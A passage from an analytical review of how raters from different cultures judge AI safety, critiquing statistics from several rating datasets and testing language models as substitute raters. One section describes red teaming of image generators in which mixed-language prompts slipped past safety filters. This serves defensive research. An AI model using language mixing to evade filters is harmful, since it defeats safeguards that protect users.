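Raters might also differ because the word "offensive" means different things to them. Davani and colleagues tested this by giving half of D3CODE's raters a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and rude or vulgar language meant to insult a person or group. The other half used their own understanding. The regions differed a little less when raters had the definition, but still clearly (the F statistic for region was 15.22 with it and 18.95 without).

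Neither figure is comparable with the 31.48 for the whole dataset, because F grows with the number of raters and each figure comes from only half of them. The drop from 18.95 to 15.22 could also be due to chance, which would typically move each figure by about three if the study were repeated with new raters. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a definition doesn't remove regional differences, but hardly any that it reduces them. Adding the definition to the model for all raters left F at 31.54, but that adjusts only for the definition's average effect on ratings. Testing whether it brings regions closer together would require adding an interaction between region and definition.

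A definition also has to use words such as "rude" and "hurtful", which people interpret by local standards. A more detailed definition, with examples, might reduce the gap further, but it would then be hard to tell whether the raters had understood the question better or had adopted the researchers' norms.

To rule out these explanations, a study could start by randomly assigning people who read both English and, say, Vietnamese well to rate in one language or the other. The two groups would then be alike in everything else, so comparing them would show how much the language changes the ratings. The team could recruit some raters face to face from a random sample of households to see how far online workers differ from their neighbours. Along with collecting scores, it could ask which of two chatbot replies is worse, so that a preference for high numbers couldn't affect the answer. If Vietnamese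 and New Zealand raters still chose differently, scale habits, English and online recruitment would no longer be good explanations. Comparing pairs of replies can't show which country is stricter overall, so the team could also ask whether the chatbot should have been allowed to send each reply. A "yes" would at least have the same practical meaning in both countries.

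## How large the effect is and how many unsafe items a narrow rater pool would miss

A developer needs to know how large the differences between countries are, whatever causes them. Recruiting raters in more countries is hardly worth the money if it would change one label in a thousand, but ignoring a change of one in ten would be hard to justify. Researchers have measured the differences by how far apart the groups' ratings are and by how many items one group would call unsafe while the others called them safe.

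### Gaps between groups on a common scale

The widest gap between regions in D3CODE's ratings of online comments was 0.39 points, between Arab Culture and Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.22 for these regions, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from Arab Culture would be higher than one from Sinosphere about 58% of the time. The gap between Black and White raters of DIVE's generated images was about the same size (57% by the same measure).

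Those standard deviations include differences between comments and inconsistency in people's judgements, which have nothing to do with who is rating. The gap is larger relative to the differences in strictness between raters, which have a standard deviation of about 0.66 points in Saakyan and colleagues' model of D3CODE. The gap is about 0.6 of that, so a random rater from Arab Culture would be stricter than a random rater from Sinosphere about two-thirds of the time. The variance shares that Davani's team published imply a wider spread between raters, which would lower this to about 63%.

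The table uses the typical spread in strictness between raters as the unit for all three datasets. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of models that include both demographics and cultural zones.

| Dataset | What people rated | Widest gap between zones | Gap between women and men | Widest gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
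| D3CODE | Online comments | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| CREHate | Online posts, for hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The D3CODE comparison tends to exaggerate the effect of culture relative to gender, because the widest gap among six zones will usually be larger than the gap between two genders. Gender also had opposite effects in different zones, which mostly cancelled out. In CREHate, Black raters were more lenient than White raters by 0.60 on this scale, which is larger than the gap between zones.

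The DICES-990 figures come from coefficients of 1.80 in log-odds for living in India and 1.25 for being Gen X or older rather than millennial. For example, under the model, a typical millennial Asian man in the United States has a 9% chance of calling a moderately harmful conversation unsafe. That chance would be 25% if he were Gen X or older, and 37% if he were a millennial living in India. But the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 3.03 for India and from 0.74 to 1.77 for age, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. The effect of age may also depend on the country. When the team let it differ between the two countries, older raters were stricter by 1.53 in log-odds in the United States and no stricter in India.

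The effect can also be measured by how much of the consistent difference between raters is explained by culture. Saakyan and colleagues report that adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics reduced rater variance by 4.64% on average. This figure is the average of all eight results in their table, although they give it while discussing the six datasets where zones improved the fit. Those six average 5.9%, largely because of an 18.5% reduction in CulturalFrames, where each culture judged different pictures. The other five average 3.4%.

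A cut of 4.64% is about what we would see if raters came from two equally large groups whose average strictness differed by 0.44 times the typical spread. A random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other about 62% of the time.

The effects are even smaller as a share of all the variation in ratings, including differences between items. Demographics and zones together account for about 1% in D3CODE and less than 0.5% in CREHate. In DICES-990, experts' judgements of each conversation's harmfulness account for 4%. Adding demographics raises this to 9%, and then adding zones raises it to 11%.

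### Two analyses of the same comments

Two 2026 analyses of D3CODE seem to disagree about culture, but they tested different things and can both be right. Saakyan and colleagues found that zones clearly improved predictions. Maurer and colleagues, whose method shrinks weak effects towards zero, found no country whose own effect held up in both halves of the raters.

The first team tested five zone terms together. Their published results imply a chi-square of about 190, whereas five terms with no effect would average 5. A joint test can detect an effect even if no single term is large. The second team judged 816 possible effects one at a time, with only about 2,150 raters in each half, or roughly 100 per country. Even without shrinkage, a country would have to differ from the United States by about 0.15 points before its 90% interval excluded zero.

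Maurer and colleagues also left region out of their model and kept only country, so it had no term for what neighbouring countries share. If five countries in a region were each 0.1 points stricter than the United States, a test of the whole region could detect this with 500 raters, but separate tests of each country would probably miss all five differences.

The disagreement also has a more technical cause. Their model lets the effect of country vary with each of a rater's six moral scores. The term for Egypt therefore measures the gap between Egyptians and Americans who score zero on all six, which is impossible because the scores run from 1 to 5. Suppose Egyptians are 0.3 points stricter than Americans among people who score 4 on care, and the gap shrinks by 0.1 for every point below that. Egyptians would be stricter at every score above 1, but the term for Egypt would be −0.1. The country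 effects that held up in both halves were combinations, such as Egypt with socio-economic status, as we might expect from such a model.

However, the zone results look more certain than they should because the model has no baseline for each country. The variance shares from Davani and colleagues imply that countries within a region differ by about 0.18 points. With three or four countries per zone, that variation alone gives the difference between two zones a standard error of about 0.13 or 0.14 points, while the published intervals imply about 0.03. With the larger standard error, the African-Islamic and Latin American zones, which were about 0.3 points stricter than the English-Speaking zone, would still be just over two standard errors from it. The other three zones, with gaps of 0.16 to 0.18 points, would not be clearly different from it.

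D3CODE is good evidence that strictness varies with where people live, but much weaker evidence of which zones or countries are stricter.

### Counting items that only one quadrant calls unsafe

A gap of a few tenths of a point hardly matters for a recipe or a death threat. It matters for borderline items, where a slightly stricter group can turn a "safe" label into an "unsafe" one. Saakyan and colleagues tried to count these items. They call an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one value quadrant would probably call it unsafe. Their method has five steps:

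1. Turn every rating into "safe" or "unsafe". On a five-point scale, anything above the lowest point counts as unsafe. This would have made all 66 topics in Severity unsafe, so there only the top two answers count.
2. Count the votes in each quadrant. A quadrant takes part only if at least three of its raters judged the item and they were not all of the same gender, age group or ethnicity. The team dropped the ethnicity rule for four datasets where it was impossible to apply or would have excluded a whole quadrant.
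3. Estimate the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe.
4. For each quadrant, multiply that probability by the probabilities that each of the other quadrants would call the item safe.
5. Flag the item if the result is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

The third step is there because three raters are a poor guide to a whole quadrant. The method starts by treating every possible unsafe rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If k of n raters then say "unsafe", the estimate of the true rate follows a curve called a Beta distribution:

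unsafe rate ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The share of this curve above one half is the probability that a majority would rate the item unsafe. With three raters, that probability is 0.06 if none of them votes unsafe, 0.31 if one does, 0.69 if two do and 0.94 if all three do. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt, because three raters can agree by chance.

With two quadrants of three raters each, the fourth step gives these scores:

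| Unsafe votes in each quadrant | Stricter quadrant says unsafe | Other quadrant says safe | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3 and 1 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | No |

One of the flagged comments in D3CODE calls the Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will take to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. These two quadrants alone give a score of 0.98. A post in CREHate congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to it, but only one of the five Singaporeans did, which gives a score of 0.86. The team links the first split to reverence for religious institutions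 and the second to the stigmatisation of sexuality, but says many other splits are hard to explain.

The table shows how many items the method flagged and how the rate changes if the score has to exceed 0.7. CulturalFrames and PRISM are missing because people from different quadrants didn't rate the same items.

| Dataset | What people rated | Usable items | Flagged at 0.5 | Rate at 0.5 | Rate at 0.7 |
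|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images with prompts | 887 | 123 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 990 | 130 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | Online posts, for hate speech | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | Text, for hate speech | 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| D3CODE | Online comments, for offensiveness | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | Harmful topics, for how upsetting they are | 66 | 2 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

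The paper's headline figure of roughly 10% comes from averaging the six rates, which gives 10.5%. The average gives one flagged text out of nine in NLPositionality as much weight as 485 comments in D3CODE, but this makes little difference, since pooling all the items gives 11.5%.

The threshold makes a much bigger difference. Raising it to 0.7 lowers the average to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 lowers it to 0.4%. Part of this fall comes from the method itself. Votes of 3–1 and 2–0 score 0.64, so they can't pass a threshold of 0.7. Two quadrants of three raters can't score above 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 would never flag their items, however much they disagreed. DICES-990 has about 50 raters per conversation, far more than any other dataset except Severity, and it has the highest rate at 0.7.

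### What the 10% is a percentage of

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that about 10% of unsafe items could be missed, and they call this figure a false negative rate. A false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that are missed, but they divide by all items, including those that everybody considers safe.

Counts published for another experiment can be used to calculate the share of unsafe items that a pool from one country would miss. In DICES-990, a majority of raters in India probably considered 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe. The method flagged 107 of these as acceptable to raters in the United States, so an all-American pool would miss at least 48% of the conversations that Indian raters considered unsafe. An all-Indian pool would miss at least 23 of the 127 conversations that American raters considered unsafe, or 18%.

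The shares are lower in datasets with more quadrants, partly because an item counts only if every other quadrant accepts it. If two quadrants object to a comment and two accept it, the comment isn't counted, even though a pool from either accepting quadrant would miss the problem. In CREHate, the method flagged 92 of the 687 posts that Singaporeans probably considered hateful, or 13%. In D3CODE, the figure for traditional, survival-oriented countries is 289 of 2,646 comments, or 11%.

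The 10% figure is therefore an estimate of what an otherwise complete pool would miss by leaving out one quadrant. Many real pools draw raters from one or two countries and could miss considerably more.

### How many items chance would flag

Some flags will be false alarms, because small groups of raters often disagree by chance. Saakyan and colleagues don't report how many items their method would flag if quadrants made no difference. A simple calculation, not theirs, gives a rough estimate.

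Suppose that 30% of people in every quadrant would call an item unsafe. No quadrant has an unsafe majority, so any flag is a mistake. With two quadrants of three raters each, the chance that their counts of unsafe votes are 2 and 0 is 13.0%, the chance of 3 and 1 is 2.4%, and the chance of 3 and 0 is 1.9%. The method would therefore flag about 17% of such items, a larger share than it flagged in any of the real datasets.

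The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups and other unsafe rates, always with two quadrants that don't differ.

| Raters in each quadrant | 10% would say "unsafe" | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 17% | 21% | 22% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 31% |

Larger groups of raters nearly eliminate false alarms for items that most people accept, but they produce more false alarms for items that split people evenly. When half of all people object, chance decides each quadrant's majority, and adding raters only increases the method's confidence in that result. This matters because D3CODE and DIVE include many divisive items by design.

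More quadrants reduce the problem, because an item has to look safe in all the other quadrants. With four quadrants of three raters and an unsafe rate of 30%, about 5% of items would be flagged by chance.

A realistic baseline has to account for the mix of items in a dataset. It is easiest to calculate for CREHate, because five people from each of five countries judged every post. The published model of how much the posts vary implies that only about a quarter of them have an unsafe rate between 35% and 65%. If the Singaporeans, the South Africans and the 15 raters from the other three countries had all come from one population, the method would have flagged about 5% of posts, but it flagged 11.1%.

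That estimate is rough, but the same description of the posts also predicts that two random groups of five people would disagree on 19% of them, which matches what Lee and colleagues found when they shuffled the real labels. Chance could therefore account for nearly half of CREHate's culturally sensitive posts, and the rest probably reflect some difference between the quadrants.

### Lopsided flags and unequal groups

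Counting flagged conversations by which group considered them unsafe can help separate chance from real differences. In DICES-990, the method flagged 107 conversations that only Indian raters considered unsafe and 23 that only American raters did. Two similar groups would produce roughly equal numbers by chance.

False majorities are more common in smaller groups, and the Indian group was slightly smaller: at most 53 of the 119 raters lived in India. Suppose 20 Indian and 30 American raters judge each conversation, and 40% of people in both countries would call it unsafe. Chance would then flag about 16% of conversations, with a ratio of only about 3 to 2 between the two directions. If 30% would call it unsafe, the ratio would be 3 to 1, but chance would flag only about 2% of conversations. Neither result is close to the observed one, in which 13% of conversations were flagged at a ratio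 of nearly 5 to 1.

If all 23 flags in the American direction were false alarms, and the Indian direction had as many, 84 conversations would remain in the Indian direction. That is about 8% of the dataset, which seems a reasonable rough estimate of the share of conversations these Indian raters judged more strictly.

A different group of Indian raters might not have done the same, because each person in DICES-990 judged about 430 conversations. The calculations above account for chance variation in how people vote on an item, but not in who signed up.

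DIVE has the highest rate of culturally sensitive items, yet adding zones to a model that already included demographics did not improve its predictions for DIVE. Small groups probably explain much of this. Each image had about 32 raters, but on 113 of the 1,000 images, fewer than two quadrants had enough varied raters to be included, so the smaller quadrants must often have had only a few people.

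If one quadrant has three raters, another has 25, and 30% of people in both would call an image unsafe, then by chance the small quadrant alone would object to about 20% of images, and the large quadrant alone to less than 1%. The uneven split of flags in DIVE, where 85 of the 123 came from the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, is therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference. Ethnicity could also explain the split, because the method excludes a quadrant only if all its raters have the same ethnicity. A quadrant with nine South Asian raters and one White rater would be kept.

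The pattern in D3CODE is more convincing. The same quadrant alone objected to 6.5% of the comments it could be tested on, compared with 2.9% for secular, self-expressive countries and 0.9% for secular, survival-oriented ones. These percentages follow the same order as the three quadrants' average strictness in the regression, although group sizes could still affect them.

A permutation test that shuffled the quadrants among the raters would give a better baseline for every dataset. The shuffled groups would be as unequal as the real ones and contain the same strict and lenient people, so the excess of the real counts over the shuffled ones would be a fairer estimate of how many items depend on culture. Saakyan and colleagues describe their results as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, and they warn on the project's website that each quadrant has few raters per item.

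### Whose majority should count

Recruiting raters from every quadrant wouldn't change many labels if the overall majority still decided them. For example, the comment about the Catholic Church had five votes for "offensive" and eight against in the two quadrants that the paper lists, so a majority vote would still label it inoffensive. A developer who wants the missing perspective to affect the labels also has to change how votes are combined.

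The simplest change is to label an item unsafe whenever a majority in any quadrant objects. In DICES-990, this would raise the number of unsafe conversations from the 127 (13%) that American raters objected to to at least 234 (24%). A chatbot trained on these labels would learn to avoid at least 107 kinds of reply that most American raters found acceptable. Some might be jokes, but others might contain medical or political information that people want.

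With small groups, the rule would also block many items by accident. Suppose that 30% of people in each of the four quadrants object to an item, and three raters from each quadrant judge it. The chance that at least one quadrant has an unsafe majority is 62%. If the 12 votes were pooled, the chance of an unsafe majority would be only 4%. A developer could reduce these accidents by asking ten more people from the objecting quadrant before blocking the item. If only 30% of that quadrant objects, the chance that most of the new raters would call the item unsafe is less than 5%.

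Saakyan and colleagues warn against always siding with the group that says "unsafe", because this could make models refuse too much or censor legitimate speech. They prefer to adjust a model to the place where people use it. An Indian version of a chatbot could then be more cautious about the 107 conversations while the American version stayed the same. Adjusting by place is a sensible default for a chatbot, but it works less well for generated images, which people can post anywhere. It also treats everyone in a country as if they agreed with the majority there.

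The choice of threshold also depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Saakyan and colleagues justify 0.5 by the serious harm of missing unsafe content, but 0.5 makes sense when a missed harm and a needless block are equally bad. If a missed harm were nine times as bad, any score above 0.1 would be worth acting on. Where a needless block is worse, as with health advice, the threshold should be above 0.5.

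Yes-or-no votes also don't record how strongly people object. In *Pluralis*, three mildly uncomfortable raters count the same as three furious ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, asks raters to score from 1 to 5 how strongly people in one country would react if somebody broke a norm. A score of 5 means strong offence across most of the population, and 1 means that the norm isn't sensitive or that people no longer observe it. A developer could use such scores to act on serious local offences and leave minor ones alone. However, the scale combines how many people would be offended with how offended they would be, so it's unclear how to score something that deeply offends a small minority.

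Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle which objections a developer should act on. The comment about the Catholic Church criticises a powerful institution, while the post about Uganda celebrates hostility to gay people. The sensitivity score doesn't distinguish between them, because in each case one quadrant objects and another doesn't. Following local majorities would leave the Uganda post up in Singapore, where it might harm gay people. Davani and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between respecting a culture's values and protecting marginalised people within it. They recommend involving the affected communities and relying on international efforts to protect human rights. That seems right to me but incomplete, because a developer would still have to decide what to do when most of a community objects to the rights themselves.

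## Recruiting raters across cultures and using language models in their place

Even a modest cultural effect can change hundreds of labels in a large dataset, so developers have a reason to recruit raters from more places. Saakyan and colleagues recommend setting quotas for value quadrant as well as for age, gender and ethnicity. Developers who can't survey raters' values or ask which culture they identify with should record where each rater was born or has lived longest. They should then analyse the ratings with a multilevel model, so that a few strict raters don't make their whole group look strict.

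Quadrant quotas would change most existing rater pools. The eight datasets the team reviewed have few raters from secular, survival-oriented countries or from traditional, self-expressive ones. Full balance would be expensive because crossing the four quadrants with DIVE's 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity would make 120 combinations, some of them very hard to fill. A multilevel model can be fitted without raters in every combination, so researchers could settle for a similar mix of ages and genders in each quadrant.

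A quota for quadrants also doesn't specify which countries to recruit from. Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.7 points within a country, and country averages have a standard deviation of 0.18 points within a quadrant, which is roughly what D3CODE suggests. With 100 raters from one country, the standard error of the quadrant's average is √(0.7²/100 + 0.18²), or 0.19 points. With 20 raters from each of five countries, it is √(0.7²/100 + 0.18²/5), or 0.11. Spreading the same number of raters over more countries gives a much more precise estimate, although recruiting in five countries would probably cost more.

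Better records also make raters easier to identify, as Saakyan and colleagues warn. Thirty demographic combinations and 50 countries of birth make 1,500 possible profiles, so in a pool the size of DIVE's, many raters would have a unique profile. A team could publish each rater's quadrant instead of their country, but then other researchers couldn't check whether one country accounted for a quadrant's results.

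### Judging by local law and custom

Parrish and colleagues designed the ratings in Pluralis for developers who need to know whether a reply could get a user into trouble, regardless of what people think of it. Three bilingual raters who know the place from experience first check that a chatbot's reply is coherent enough to judge. They then decide whether it encourages or enables material harm, an illegal act or physical danger under local law and custom.

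The raters answer a separate question about whether the reply is culturally appropriate. Encouraging someone in Taiwan to give a clock as a present is safe but inappropriate, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Raters also score the severity of each violation from 1 to 5.

This is a different task from giving a personal rating. A Singaporean who sees nothing wrong with e-cigarettes should still mark advice to bring one into the country as unsafe. If two raters disagree about that advice, at least one is probably mistaken about the law, whereas two of DIVE's raters can disagree about how harmful they find an image and both be right. Recruiting more people helps measure how common a reaction is, but one well-informed person may be enough to settle a question of law.

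Customs are less clear-cut, and raters in some countries still disagreed despite having written standards. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Three raters are plenty when alpha is above 0.9, but in India a different three might often have produced a different majority. High agreement can also come from leaving people out. Singapore's raters were Malay and Tamil speakers, with none from the country's Chinese majority.

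Pluralis can't show whether Pakistani raters are stricter than Taiwanese ones, because fewer than 1% of its text-image pairs appear in more than one place. Its labels can also go out of date when laws or customs change, so Parrish and colleagues plan to have people re-rate the items periodically.

### Finding local harms through red teaming

Raters can only judge the items a research team gives them. If nobody on the team knows that an image is a bad omen in Ghana, even a perfectly balanced pool of raters will never see it. One remedy is to involve local people in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce something harmful.

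In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at four universities looked for harmful output from image generators. The universities were in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. The researchers chose these cities partly because they are not capitals or major hubs. Each university could recruit up to 200 students, with up to 15 staff to supervise them. After workshops on AI safety, the students wrote prompts in any language they liked, looked at 12 images for each prompt and submitted any they considered harmful. They submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs over 12 weeks.

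Many of the problems don't fit the usual safety categories. Students in Ghana objected to an image of a man waving with his left hand and one of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo. Indian students objected to images of people wearing sandals in a temple and of the national flag used as a blanket. Some images misrepresented the culture, such as one of a White man operating on a sheep, produced by a request for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people.

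Rastogi and colleagues compared the results with Adversarial Nibbler, the online challenge that supplied DIVE's images. An estimated 57% of its participants were in North America. The Nibbler prompts mentioned something culturally specific more often than the students' prompts did (74% against 58%), but they relied heavily on art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and law. One person had written much of the Nibbler material that didn't resemble the students' prompts, which is a risk when anyone can submit without limit.

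The students often mixed English with local languages, which exposed a weakness in safety filters. For example, a prompt about serving raw pork in a "masjid" passed as safe, but the same prompt with the word "mosque" didn't. ShieldGemma, a model that screens prompts, missed 39% of the prompts it flagged in English when they were in their original mixed form. Perspective API, a toxicity detector, missed 25% by the same measure.

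These percentages overstate how lenient the filters are towards mixed language, because some prompts were flagged only in mixed form. Perspective API flagged 20.9% of the prompts in English and 20.6% in mixed form, but the two sets of flagged prompts differed. Mixing languages seems to affect the filter's consistency more than its leniency.

A submission shows that one student considered an image harmful and that a supervisor accepted it, but not how many people in Cape Coast would agree. The organisers encouraged novel prompts, and the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt, so the number of images about omens doesn't measure how much people care about them. The students were also younger and better educated than their neighbours, and probably more exposed to Western media. A developer could use red teaming to find possible harms, then ask a broader local pool to rate them.

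This work can be hard on the people who do it. In Punjab, the project paid for a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service. The work also raises the question of how a model should respond in some cases. It isn't obvious, for example, that an image generator should refuse to draw a man waving with his left hand, and Rastogi and colleagues leave the question open.

### Language models as substitute raters

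Language models can rate thousands of items in minutes, so developers would save a lot of money if models could predict how people in different places would rate them. Researchers have been testing versions of this idea for several years, including a 2024 study in which Movva, Koh and Pierson compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of different groups of people.

Saakyan and colleagues used 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE to test whether four models could predict the majority verdict of each value quadrant. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on about 65% of the items and tested them on another 20%. They didn't train Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Nano on the ratings, but gave them a description of the values on the map's two axes and asked them to answer as a rater from each quadrant would.

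The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe items a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. A perfect model scores 1. As a baseline, they used a program that always answers "unsafe". If p is the share of items that a quadrant considers unsafe, the program's score is:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In DICES-990 most conversations are safe, so the program scored only about 0.30 on average. The models beat it there and on CREHate. In D3CODE, where each quadrant considers between 36% and 60% of the comments unsafe, the program scored about 0.65, and the models didn't reliably do better. They did worst on the two quadrants that are scarce in the datasets, where no model clearly beat the program.

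The human verdicts may be part of the problem, because a quadrant's majority can come from as few as three raters. If 40% of people in the quadrant would call a comment unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will have an "unsafe" majority 35% of the time. A model that correctly predicted the quadrant's view would then be marked wrong. The secular, survival-oriented quadrant had enough raters for only about 250 of the roughly 900 test comments in D3CODE, so its verdicts probably depend on particularly few people.

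All four models were also small, and the two prompted ones ran with low reasoning effort. Their results are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, since those might know much more about life in each country. But stronger models would still be tested against the same unreliable verdicts, so a fair test would need more raters as well as a better model.

### Telling a model whom to imitate

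A larger study shows that describing a rater to a model can make its predictions worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, first with no information about the rater and then with one or two characteristics, such as "Black" or "woman". The study left out the chatbot conversations in DICES-350 because that dataset uses a different rating scale.

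The team compared the model's probabilities for the five possible answers with the answers that people in the group gave. They measured how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the people's answers. Moving 10% of the probability by two points, for example, counts as 0.2. The largest possible distance is 4, so the score is:

closeness = 1 − (distance ÷ 4)

In one example, two men gave a comment the second-lowest offensiveness rating and two gave it the middle one. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama rated the comment more offensive than the men did. Its distance from their answers was 0.97, which gives a closeness of 0.76. When the team told it to answer as a man, the distance fell to 0.35 and the closeness rose to 0.91.

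That improvement wasn't typical. Profiles made almost no difference on average among instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots. But in offensiveness ratings, asking a model to answer as a Black rater reduced its closeness to Black raters by 0.074, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The reduction was 0.087 for Black women.

The next table suggests why. It shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average of all raters, and how far the profile moved the models' ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

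| Group | Actual difference from all raters | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, but models given a woman's profile rated them as more offensive. Black raters' ratings did differ from other people's, and the models exaggerated that difference by about half. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles evoke stereotypes. For politeness, the profiles mostly raised ratings that had been too low. This brought the models' ratings closer to people's, but for reasons that had little to do with the group.

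Models still match some groups of raters better than others when the profile is left out. All 23 models were closest to college-educated raters, and most were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgements of what is reasonable in law. Every model family's answers were closer to those of men and of White, older and more educated people than to those of others.

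Larger models were closer to people overall but no better at using the profiles. Results from opinion surveys are more mixed. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), larger models predicted individuals' answers better and gained more from detailed profiles. But in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), models given several traits mostly responded to one or two of them, and the newer GPT-5.5 had the same problem. Neither study concerns safety ratings, and Occhipinti and colleagues had no information on raters' countries, so it remains unclear whether a strong model could imitate Indian raters better than it imitates Black Americans.

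### Models that judge by fixed standards

A model could instead apply written standards, as the raters in Pluralis do. This avoids guessing how a group feels, but the ratings depend heavily on which model is used and how the developer instructs it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, and 67% gave ratings that differed significantly from people's. The average error was above 0.5 for 83% of the combinations when rating toxicity, compared with 3% when rating sentiment. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the toxicity error by about 35%.

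Parrish and colleagues also combined several models in their automated evaluator for Pluralis. When the main models disagree, another breaks the tie. The team studied cases where the models and the human raters disagreed and repeatedly revised the instructions in response. These revisions raised accuracy by 4.7% for safety and 18.9% for cultural appropriateness.

The evaluator still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had identified in the replies of chatbots that seldom misbehave. A developer who relied on it would greatly underestimate the problem, unless false alarms made up the difference. The safety grade for one of the three chatbots answering in Hindi also ranged from "Excellent" to "Poor" depending on how strict a judge the team used. Parrish and colleagues recommend using the evaluator to decide which replies people should look at, not to replace human raters.

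### Sorting items for human raters

A model might be more useful for finding the items that need raters from several cultures. A developer could send most items to a small pool of raters and pay for a broader one only where the model predicts disagreement. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3CODE, which a majority of raters would probably call unsafe in only one quadrant. They trained Gemma-3-4B and DeBERTa-Large to distinguish these comments from 485 that raters in every quadrant considered safe.

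Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Both scores were roughly 15% lower than on the easier task of distinguishing comments everyone considered safe from those everyone considered unsafe. Half the comments in the test were sensitive, so even a program that flagged every comment would have scored 0.67. Gemma's advantage over that program was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and DeBERTa's wasn't (p = 0.071).

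In practice, far fewer than half of all items are sensitive. An F1 score of 0.72 could mean that a classifier finds 80% of the sensitive comments and wrongly flags about 42% of the others. Suppose a developer used it on 1,000 comments, of which 110 were sensitive. At those rates, it would flag about 460 comments, including 88 of the sensitive ones. The developer would avoid paying for the broader pool on more than half the comments but would miss 22 that needed it. That saving might be worthwhile on a tight budget, but 460 comments picked at random would include about 50 of the sensitive ones.

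After training on D3CODE, neither classifier could reliably find sensitive items in CREHate or DICES-990, and training on all three datasets together didn't clearly help. The tests were small, with only 18 sensitive conversations from DICES-990, so they could have missed a modest ability. Still, developers with a new kind of item should expect to collect ratings from several cultures before they can train a classifier. Those ratings would also need to be more reliable than D3CODE's, because chance probably accounts for some of its 485 sensitive comments.

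### Training models on different groups' ratings

The choice of raters matters most if it changes how the finished model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five chatbot replies to prompts related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, and raters scored them from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Most replies had about three raters, whose scores differed in 85% of cases.

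Ali and colleagues then trained seven existing models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of different groups. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings, so differences in the results shouldn't come from the amount of data. Training on women's ratings improved the models' toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points compared with training on men's. Emotional awareness results were 5.0 points better with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.7 points better with White raters' than with Black raters'.

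GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the trained models' replies, so the scores don't show that White liberals give better feedback. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness much as that group does, models trained on White liberals' ratings will seem to improve more. The open-weight models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested tended to agree most with White raters. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out this bias, because the experts could have shared it. Having Black and conservative people score the replies as well would be a better test.

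Technical choices had larger effects. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no scale. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that teaches a model to favour one reply over another, reduced toxicity about eight times as much as a method that scores several replies to the same prompt and rewards those that score above average.

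The advantage of keeping every rating could partly come from having more data. Majority voting reduces the 5,475 toxicity ratings to one label for each of the 1,761 replies, about a third as many. The raters have already done the work, so keeping their individual answers costs a developer almost nothing, whereas recruiting new groups can be expensive.

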